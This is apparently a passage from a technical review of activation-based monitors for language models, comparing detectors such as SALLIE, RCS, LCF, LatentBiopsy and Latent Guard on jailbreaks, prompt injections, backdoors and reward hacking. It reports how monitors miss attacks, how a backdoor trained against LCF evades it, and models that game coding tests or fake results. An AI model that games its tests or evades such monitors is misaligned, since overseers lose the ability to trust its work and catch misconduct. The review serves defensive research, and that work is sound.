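Azov and colleagues set each threshold so that SALLIE would flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. With Phi-3.5, it flagged three of 600 harmless test texts (0.5%). This is weak evidence that the true rate is above 0.1%, because a true rate of 0.1% would produce three or more false alarms in about one test in 40. Chance can't explain the other overshoots, which were 36 of 600 harmless texts (6%) with Gemma-3 and 49 of 460 harmless images (11%) with Phi-3.5.

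Much of this probably comes from the validation data. About 98% of the harmless validation texts are exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, while the harmless test texts are hotel reviews, general instructions and yes-or-no questions about a passage. A threshold that suits exam questions may not suit general instructions, and SALLIE flagged 11% of those on Gemma-3. For images, the 0.06 threshold on Phi-3.5 stayed within the limit on validation pictures but flagged 37% of the 60 pictures from one test source.

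Miss rates changed even more. On text, Phi-3.5 missed 3% of validation attacks and 34% of test attacks. The validation text contained jailbreaks but no prompt injections. That difference can't fully explain the increase, because Phi-3.5 also missed 39% of the jailbreaks in the test.

An operator who planned staffing around the validation limit for false alarms would have too few reviewers. A service that handles a million harmless texts a day would expect 1,000 false alarms at that limit. At the rates in the test, it would get 5,000 with Phi-3.5 and 60,000 with Gemma-3. A team hired to review 1,000 alarms would have to leave most of them unreviewed or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold would miss more attacks than the published results suggest.

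A detector can flag more harmless prompts in real traffic than its threshold was set to allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, an activation detector with an archive of 1,600 prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Replacing the archive with a probe wouldn't fix this, since a probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts flagged 20% of the user prompts on Llama-2.

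Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target, but the stricter thresholds missed many attacks from some families. Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced some of MTK's malicious prompts with ones built like a particular attack, keeping the archive the same size. Detection of one family could improve while detection of others got worse. Adding cases to a larger archive could have a similar effect, since new attacks may raise the scores of harmless requests near them and force the operator to raise the threshold for all requests.

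An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs a large sample of their own harmless traffic. Even zero false alarms among the 460 harmless test images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. A threshold certified with a statistical guarantee doesn't remove this need, because the guarantee assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration data.

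### Carrying settings to another model

Each model needs its own archive of vectors, but an operator might hope to reuse the same number of neighbours, range of layers, amount of compression and threshold across models. Azov and colleagues compared three "calibration regimes", or ways of choosing these settings.

In the shared regime, SALLIE uses one complete group of settings for text and one for images, both chosen using validation results from Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. The layer range is a fraction of the model's depth, so it can apply to models with different numbers of layers. The threshold-only regime keeps these settings but resets the threshold for each model. Full calibration searches all the settings again for each model, trying 175 combinations before setting the threshold.

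| F1 on the test data | Shared | Threshold-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

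Azov and colleagues kept Gemma-4-E2B out of the search for shared settings, so it is the cleanest test of whether those settings transfer. Lowering the image threshold from 0.90 to 0.61 raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98. The scores imply that the miss rate on image attacks fell from about 48% to 3.6%, while only three of 460 harmless images set off an alarm. The lookup already ranked attacks above harmless images, but the shared threshold was too high for this model.

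The improvement on text is smaller. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and the share of text attacks missed fell from about 55% to 33%. The false-alarm rate was 2.3%, which is 23 times the validation limit.

Resetting the threshold is also easy. The lowest threshold within the false-alarm limit always misses the fewest attacks, so an operator can find it using only harmless data, although the archive still needs labelled attacks. An operator may need to reset the threshold even after just updating a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that after one update, a probe's old 1% threshold flagged 15.12% of benign prompts, while AUROC barely changed.

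Gemma-4 is a fairly easy case, though, because the shared settings were based partly on Gemma-3. Like Gemma-4, SmolVLM2 was not used to choose them, and the transfer to it failed. On text, no threshold kept false alarms within the limit on the validation data, and the closest one gave an F1 of 0.32. On Gemma-3's images, the new threshold was almost the same as the old one, and F1 improved only when full calibration moved the lookup to later layers.

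Full calibration doesn't always help. For images on Phi-3.5, it reduced misses from 2.5% to zero but raised false alarms from zero to 10.7%. The search covered 175 combinations and may have picked one that happened to suit the validation data.

### Learning the distance first

The closest earlier method is Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which Hua and colleagues introduced in 2025 for detecting jailbreaks in vision-language models. SALLIE measures distances between nearly unprocessed activations, whereas RCS first trains a small neural network on labelled cases to map each activation to 256 numbers, so that harmful and benign cases lie further apart. In principle, the neighbours RCS finds should then share more than a topic or length.

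In the version that Azov and colleagues tested, RCS then computes

$$s(q) = d_{40}^{\text{benign}}(q) - d_{40}^{\text{malicious}}(q)$$

where each term is the distance from the new case $q$ to its 40th-nearest neighbour of that class. A case close to many attacks and far from harmless examples gets a high score. RCS uses a single layer, and the network needs training again for each new model.

Both methods used the same data, activations and 0.1% limit on validation false alarms. The RCS figures are averages over three training runs. The overall RCS error rates below combine the published rates for each category.

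| | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, SALLIE | 0.87 | 0.875 | 20% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5, RCS | 0.91 | 0.871 | 4% | 22% |
| Gemma-3, SALLIE | 0.84 | 0.85 | 26% | 3% |
| Gemma-3, RCS | 0.81 | 0.80 | 22% | 17% |
| SmolVLM2, SALLIE | 0.52 | 0.68 | 65% | 0.1% |
| SmolVLM2, RCS | 0.18 | 0.54 | 88% | 4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass. SALLIE leads on balanced accuracy for all three models, though only slightly on Phi-3.5, and has fewer false alarms overall on each. RCS leads on F1 for Phi-3.5 and catches more attacks on both Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3.

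RCS's F1 advantage on Phi-3.5 depends on a test set in which about 60% of the inputs are attacks. On text, RCS detects about 94% of attacks but also flags 32% of harmless inputs. If only 1% of 100,000 texts were attacks, RCS would catch about 940 of the 1,000 attacks and raise almost 32,000 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.06. SALLIE would catch about 660 and raise roughly 500 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. SALLIE is therefore clearly better than RCS on this model when attacks are rare.

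Training also makes RCS less predictable. On Gemma-3's text inputs, three runs that differed only in their random starting point reached F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32, compared with 0.85 for SALLIE. An operator could train several versions and keep the best, but would need representative data to identify it.

### Storage and search time

Storage takes more planning when a large archive covers many layers. For a model like Phi-3.5, with 3,072 numbers per vector, 65,000 cases at two bytes per number take about 0.4 GB per layer, or about 6.4 GB for 16 layers. Azov and colleagues report files ranging from 3.3 GB for SmolVLM2 to 10.7 GB for Gemma-3. Nearly all of the Gemma-3 total is the image lookup, which uses 17 layers of uncompressed vectors and apparently four bytes per number. A server can hold an archive of this size in memory and share it across requests.

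Principal component analysis (PCA) shrinks the vectors by keeping only their coordinates along the directions in which the stored vectors vary most. Keeping 64 coordinates instead of 3,072 would reduce the 6.4 GB to about 0.13 GB. PCA doesn't use labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but separates attacks from harmless requests. But on Gemma-3's images, a version with 64 coordinates did almost as well in calibration, took up 0.3 GB instead of 10.4 GB, and cut the lookup time from 1,024 milliseconds to under 50.

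Search time grows with the archive because an exact lookup compares each request with every stored vector. At 3,072 numbers per vector, this takes about 200 million multiplications per layer. An approximate nearest-neighbour index organises the vectors beforehand, for example into clusters, and searches only the most promising groups. It will sometimes miss a true neighbour, which could change a vote when $k$ is as small as 3. The index mainly saves time, although some versions also compress the vectors. Azov and colleagues used exact search and suggest an index as an improvement.

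They measured these times for inputs of 1,000 tokens, running the model on four GPUs and the lookup on an ordinary processor:

| | Model run | Text lookup | Text total | Image lookup | Image total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 174 ms | 43 ms | 217 ms | 1,024 ms | 1,198 ms |
| Phi-3.5 | 292 ms | 420 ms | 712 ms | 1,743 ms | 2,035 ms |
| SmolVLM2 | 216 ms | 44 ms | 260 ms | 322 ms | 538 ms |

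The image totals leave out the time to encode the picture. If the monitored model also answers the user, only the lookup adds time. For text on Gemma-3, it adds 43 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Without compression or an index, the 1.7 seconds it adds for images on Phi-3.5 would be hard to accept in a chat product.

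## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour from trusted examples alone

SALLIE and kNNGuard both need examples of attacks. An operator has no such examples when the model itself causes a harm nobody has seen before, for instance when a coding assistant starts faking its test results. The archive can then hold only trusted cases, so the monitor has to flag whatever differs from them.

### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

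Paul Christiano proposed a demanding version of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to swap in a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, so checking the output cannot distinguish the two cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection would identify the usual reason inside the model and raise an alarm when something else produces the same output.

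More formally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the output on input $x$, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor has to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted cases, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the trusted average.

Detecting unfamiliar behaviour is different from detecting unusual inputs. A billing question in Finnish may be new to a service, but the model may handle it in the usual way. However, the model may cheat on an ordinary coding task. Ideally, the monitor would flag only the cheating.

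Christiano expects false alarms even from a monitor that identifies reasons correctly. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever plan for stopping a thief is a new reason for the diamond to stay on camera, and it may look as suspicious as a fake. Rare innocent reasons can also cause false alarms. Suppose the diamond stays on camera for 1,000 equally common innocent reasons, and the operator can assume only that bad reasons explain at most 0.1% of the trusted cases. Each reason explains 0.1% of those cases, so the operator can't rule out that any given one is bad, and the monitor has to flag every new case that depends on a single reason.

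The proposal left open how to define a "reason" precisely and how to find one in a large model. Later experiments mostly use the distance between activations as a substitute. But an activation reflects both the input and what the model is doing with it, so a large distance could mean that either is unusual.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Johnston and colleagues tested this substitute on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer, if it named Bob. The detectors had to flag the prompts naming Bob after training only on those naming Alice.

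The trusted examples were Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test used both characters' questions from the hardest quarter, with no overlap in names or questions. Alice's test questions were therefore unfamiliar too, so a detector that responded only to novelty would have done badly.

One detector scores each test activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted activations at the same layer.

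Another uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which keeps all the trusted activations and compares how crowded different regions are. For an activation $p$, let $N_k(p)$ be its $k$ nearest trusted cases, and let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a trusted case $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The local density around $p$ is

$$\rho(p) = \left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \max\big(d(p,o),\, r_k(o)\big) \right]^{-1}$$

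and the outlier factor compares it with the density around the neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(p)}$$

Suppose a new activation is about 6 units from its neighbours, which are about 2 units from theirs. Its local outlier factor (LOF) is about 3, which is suspicious. If the neighbours were also about 6 units from theirs, its LOF would be about 1, which is normal. LOF is useful when trusted traffic includes a tight cluster of near-identical requests and a loose cluster of varied ones, because a single distance threshold would suit only one of them.

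### With and without unlabelled test data

Both detectors work in what Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, where only trusted data are available in advance. An operator who wants to catch a new behaviour the first time it happens is in this situation.

In the offline setting, the detector also gets the unlabelled test data. An operator could use this setting to search last week's logs. The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. A group of similar anomalies creates such a direction, and the method gives extra weight to distance along it.

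This probably works much less well when misbehaviour is rare, which it was not in these tests. Suppose the anomalies sit 4 standard deviations from normal cases along one direction. They raise the variance along that direction from 1 to 5 if they make up half the data, but only to 1.016 if they make up one case in 1,000, which would be hard to notice among thousands of directions.

These are the AUROC scores for quantum entropy (offline) and LOF (online), combining all layers:

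| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| City population | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| City hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
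| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| Language inference | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.572 |
| Mean | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic but unreliable on everything else. Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than LOF, with online means of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

Llama's averages slightly understate the detectors' performance because they include tasks on which Llama never learned to treat Bob differently, so there was no misbehaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues list science questions and hemispheres among these tasks, and in one passage they add language inference. Without those three tasks, the offline mean rises from 0.791 to 0.90. But the online detector performed close to chance on populations and sentiment, even though Llama did learn Bob's rule for both.

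The science questions also had an unintended flaw. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's test cases looked very different from her trusted ones. This may have hidden the difference between Alice and Bob. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the population questions had an equally extreme shift and detection on Mistral was still perfect.

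An operator couldn't have predicted this pattern from the arithmetic results, and in deployment would have no examples of the new misbehaviour to test the detector on.

### What the names gave away

In an earlier version of the datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob. A detector could do well by checking whether "Alice" was missing, without using any information about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and kept the test names out of the trusted set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, this change improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many tasks.

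The extra names may not have removed the shortcut entirely. The models had seen all 32 names during fine-tuning and could have learned which group each belonged to. Mistral had not learned to use Bob's rule on modular addition, so there was little faulty reasoning to detect, yet both detectors scored at least 0.999. They were probably detecting Bob's group of names.

The results for Bob's correct answers are also ambiguous. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, quantum entropy scored 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. The detector could be flagging normal outputs with an unusual cause, as Christiano's proposal requires, or just recognising Bob's names. A better test would include harmless prompts that contain Bob's names but on which the model reasons correctly.

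### Combining detectors

Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROC scores of Mahalanobis distance and LOF across tasks and layers. The two methods usually failed on the same tasks, so combining them is unlikely to help much where one does poorly, as on Llama's population questions. The correlation doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes on individual prompts. Two detectors could both score 0.8 on a task and miss different cases, which only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would reveal.

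Attribution is a more promising complement to activations. It estimates how much the answer would change if parts of the model's computation were different, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason. The correlation between attribution and activation detectors was only 0.60. On language inference with Mistral, LOF scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations, but on Llama attribution scored only 0.553 on the same task. Simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve the average.

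### Following the changes between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the trusted-only approach to more realistic threats. Besides jailbreaks and prompt injections, they test it on backdoors, which an attacker creates by training a model to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt.

Their method, LCF, measures what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token:

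$$\delta_\ell = h^{(\ell+1)} - h^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over 200 clean prompts. This is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between coordinates. LCF then standardises the layer scores and takes a second Mahalanobis distance over them, including correlations. With some stabilisation, 200 prompts are enough to estimate these correlations for 28 to 48 layers. LCF combines all layers because the signal peaked at different depths for different threats and models.

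The threshold aims to flag 10% of clean prompts. If a prompt exceeds it, LCF blocks the model's answer and returns a safe message.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeed | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks detected | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks with optimised gibberish detected | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
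| Plain harmful requests detected | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| False alarms in the jailbreak test | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Injected code in programming questions detected | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

The backdoor figures cover all 14 attacks on each model. Min and colleagues exclude one attack on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B because the attacked models gave backdoor-like answers even to clean prompts. Excluding them lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3% respectively, but an operator who unknowingly deployed such a model would have no reason to exclude it.

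LCF is much better at detecting odd framing than harm. On Llama-3, it catches 92% of the role-play jailbreaks but only 27% of plainly stated requests with the same kind of harmful goal, with 13% false alarms. The plain requests look more like ordinary prompts than the jailbreaks do.

The injection test has a similar weakness. Min and colleagues compare each email or programming question with a copy that contains an injected instruction, which controls for topic. LCF detected every injection that asked for a change of task. But in their examples, a bracketed label marks the injected text as an instruction to the assistant. Kale and Vishwanath addressed this problem by adding harmless text formatted like an attack. Without such text, LCF's perfect score could come partly from the label.

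False alarms are the main obstacle to using LCF. The false alarm rate in the backdoor tests averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. At 15%, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would refuse 15,000 of them. Min and colleagues attribute the excess over the 10% target to the small calibration set. Random error should sometimes push the rate below the target, but it was above 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. This suggests a systematic error, although the evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests probably share many clean prompts. One possible cause is that each calibration prompt helps set the means and standard deviations used to score it, which would make the calibration scores slightly too low.

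An attacker who knows the method can also train a backdoor to keep its LCF score low. Under the strongest pressure tested on Llama-3, one of three backdoors succeeded 76.5% of the time, and the other two 16.5% and 4%. Against a single-layer version of the detector, all three succeeded at least 90% of the time.

### One angle from 200 safe prompts

LatentBiopsy is simpler still. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, takes 200 safe prompts from Alpaca and finds the direction $c$ along which their activations vary most. For each new prompt, LatentBiopsy measures the angle between its activation $h$ and that direction:

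$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)$$

It fits a bell curve to the 200 safe angles and gives higher scores to angles further from the mean in either direction. Scoring both directions was necessary because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones on Qwen3.5-0.8B and smaller angles on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Llorente-Saguer tested three versions of each model, including one modified so that it could not refuse requests. AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. No harmful prompts went into the reference, but Llorente-Saguer used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer. That choice probably inflates the results only slightly, because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers.

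Even with these scores, the reported precision figures imply that catching 90% of harmful prompts means flagging 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. On the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this false-alarm rate is about 10%, whereas the bell curve would predict about 3%. An operator who set the threshold from the curve instead of from real traffic would get roughly three times as many false alarms as planned.

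LatentBiopsy also perfectly separated harmful prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. There are two reasons to doubt that this shows it can tolerate unfamiliar harmless requests. First, on four of the six models, XSTest prompts scored as less unusual than ordinary Alpaca prompts, so they were not unfamiliar by the detector's measure. Second, the harmful prompts, all from AdvBench, had almost identical angles, and Llorente-Saguer suggests that they share a narrow sentence template. AdvBench consists mainly of commands and XSTest mainly of questions, so sentence form alone might separate them.

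### Harmless traffic of a new kind

These tests leave out many of the unfamiliar but harmless inputs that a live service has to handle. Johnston and colleagues come closest to including them, because their normal test cases have new names and harder questions, but the format and subject stay the same. LatentBiopsy's ordinary test prompts come from the same collection as its reference set.

Min and colleagues used clean test prompts that matched the calibration data in each setting. They report that calibration on general instructions does not carry over to emails or programming questions, and they recalibrated for each. If users of a general assistant start pasting in emails before anyone has recalibrated the monitor, the false-alarm rate could rise well above the published 12% to 22%.

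A useful test would keep the threshold fixed and add harmless prompts in a new language, from a new kind of customer or about a new product. It would measure the false-alarm rate for each group, since the monitor could flag nearly all of a small group's requests without raising the overall rate much.

### What labelled misconduct adds

If an operator knows what misconduct to look for, a classifier trained on examples can usually do better. Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, which measures how the model's output changes when it skips a layer or replaces a token, then trains a classifier on labelled attacks. For plain harmful requests, the AUROC scores were:

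| | LCF, clean examples only | LLMScan, labelled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.647 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.805 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.937 | 0.981 |

LLMScan has the advantage of 65 to 113 model runs per prompt as well as labels. Min and colleagues also ran a comparison that better isolates the effect of labels. They trained classifiers on LCF's layer scores for Llama-3 and tested each on a type of backdoor missing from its training data. With the best classifier, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.4% for LCF. Known attacks can therefore help to catch unknown ones if the two are similar enough.

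Labels for the wrong target help much less. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to recognise common misconceptions, expecting it to detect Bob's errors. Its mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.846 for LOF, which used no examples of errors.

A common target is reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes as getting a high score by a strategy the developers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

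Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They recorded activations as the models wrote and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a small number of active features. A simple classifier then estimated the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these over the set of tokens $T$ and the set of layers $L$:

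$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

It raises an alarm at 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues tested it on new versions trained on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples. GPT-4o judged which answers were hacks. With 5% hacking examples in the mixture, F1 was 0.76 on Llama and about 0.90 on Qwen and Falcon. With 90%, F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94.

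The monitor's training labels show which version wrote an answer, not whether that answer was a hack. An honest answer from the hacking version is labelled as hacking, so the classifier may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning. That would help to find a badly trained model, but would be less useful for finding one bad answer among hundreds from a mostly honest model.

Bergen, Bhalla, Lee and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, also trained probes on hacking itself, in *Models know when they're reward hacking, and we can catch them at scale* (September 2026). According to *Breaking Bad* (2026), these probes can catch hacks that escape monitors of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Breaking Bad* takes an approach between looking for a known behaviour and flagging anything unfamiliar. Without using hacking examples, it builds a signal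 for the model's internal state when a task is going badly, then tests whether that state leads to hacking.

Activations are less useful when the output already reveals a hack. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that the hacks a model learned during training were often crude and obvious, while hidden hacks, where a probe would help most, almost never appeared. Operators should therefore start with a simple check of the output where one exists, such as whether the code has edited its own tests.

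### Behaviour that starts after the prompt

Like kNNGuard and SALLIE, LCF and LatentBiopsy use activations from the last prompt token. But models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an honest solution in one run and a hack in another. Both runs have the same activation at the last prompt token and therefore the same score, so no archive or threshold can separate them there.

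This limitation barely affected Johnston and colleagues' experiment, because a yes-or-no answer follows directly from the prompt. It matters far more for an agent that works on a coding task for an hour and starts cheating after its third failed test.

The signal can also appear at different times in different models. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the estimated probability of hacking was highest early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while on Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first 64 tokens might work on Llama but miss much of the signal on Qwen.

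A classifier can monitor a model's output without being trained on text that the model generated. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, point out that a model computes a token's activation the same way whether it reads or writes the token. They trained classifiers to label each token with one of seven topics, using conversations that another model had written. When two small Gemma models then wrote their own answers, the better classifiers assigned 90% to 98% of tokens to a topic that the prompt had asked about. An operator could probably also use pre-written examples to build an archive for monitoring generation, although topic is easier to recognise than misconduct.

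In the same experiment, Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk, for which their known-target classifiers had no label. The classifiers still assigned one of the seven topics to every token. Their confidence dropped enough to detect the inserted text in some versions, with AUROC between 0.80 and 0.91, but was almost useless for this in others, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.54.

Checking every token also requires a rule for combining the scores. Averaging, as Wilhelm and colleagues do, keeps one odd token from causing an alarm but can hide a short hack. If 20 tokens in a 512-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.13, far below the threshold of 0.5. Using the highest score would catch this hack but cause more false alarms on long answers.

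## Latent Guard: does a match reveal harm or only the model's refusal?

An archive of harmful requests usually contains many that the monitored model already refuses. A monitor built from such an archive adds protection only if it also catches harmful requests that the model would answer. That depends on what the stored activations have in common, which could be the harm in the request or just the model's preparation to refuse it.

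Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, designed Latent Guard to detect the harm. It doesn't keep individual cases. For each layer, it stores the average activation of about 100 harmful requests and the average activation of about 100 harmless ones. It then scores a new prompt $x$ by

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \Big[ \cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-}\big) \Big]$$

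where $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the harmful and harmless averages at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the vector that enters the first layer. Latent Guard raises an alarm if the score is zero or higher. Suppose a prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.62 to the harmful average and 0.58 to the harmless one at one layer, and 0.50 and 0.56 at another. The two layers contribute +0.04 and −0.06, so with only these layers the prompt would pass. Every layer has equal weight, however well or badly it separates the two classes.

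### Two positions at the end of a prompt

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's turn begins. The last token of the user's instruction therefore comes earlier than the last token before the reply, but the model has access to the whole request at both positions.

To find out what the model encodes at each position, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster of activations from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and requests were grouped by whether the model refused them. Latent Guard therefore uses activations from the end of the instruction.

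They also changed the activations directly while asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, pushing the activations along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along a direction associated with refusal left the answer at "No". In slides on the work, Zhao and colleagues show that the refusal direction produces "No" even for a request about making a bomb. This suggests that the refusal direction triggers the words of a refusal without making the model treat the request as harmful.

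If the harm and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could stop the model from refusing without hiding the harm from a monitor. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2 on persuasion prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a legitimate-sounding argument. Llama Guard 3, Meta's text classifier for harmful content, reached 17.8%.

### Using disagreements between models

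In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested these claims on 15 open models from four developers. Ordinary accuracy scores couldn't distinguish a detector of harm from a detector of refusal, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests.

Comparing refused and answered prompts within one model doesn't show whether a match reveals harm or only refusal, either. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard tended to give higher scores to those the model refused, with an AUROC of 0.71. But a word-count classifier with no access to the model also tended to score refused prompts higher, with an AUROC of 0.62, because models in general are more likely to refuse requests that look more harmful.

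Mishra and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models, using only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. If each model's activations reflect its own decision, its score will be higher on the prompts it refused. If both models' scores measure the same property of the request, they will rank the prompts in the same order, which can't match both models' decisions because those decisions are opposite on every prompt.

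Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's score for finding A's refusals among these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The test statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

With a shared score, an AUROC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, so $\Pi$ is 0. If both AUROCs were 0.75, $\Pi$ would be 0.5. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49.

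On 1,048 prompts chosen to produce varied refusals, Latent Guard had a median $\Pi$ of 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. This supports Zhao and colleagues' account of where the harm and refusal signals are. The separation isn't complete, though. In six of the 15 models, the score at the end of the instruction still tracked the model's own refusals of harmless prompts, even among prompts refused by the same number of other models. The test also can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

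### Detecting harm when the wording misleads

An independent signal is only useful if it also detects harm. On new prompts from familiar datasets, every monitor, including the word-count classifier, was nearly perfect, so Mishra and colleagues tested them on 2,248 reworded prompts in which harmful requests looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. The 536 harmless ones used similar wrappers or alarming words, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

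They tested 38 activation readers, which combined different scoring rules, training sets and the two positions. They also treated each model's own refusals as a monitor's flags. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught.

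These are the median results at the end of the instruction, with 2,000 training examples per class:

| | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, standardised, later layers only | 0.70 | 30.1% |
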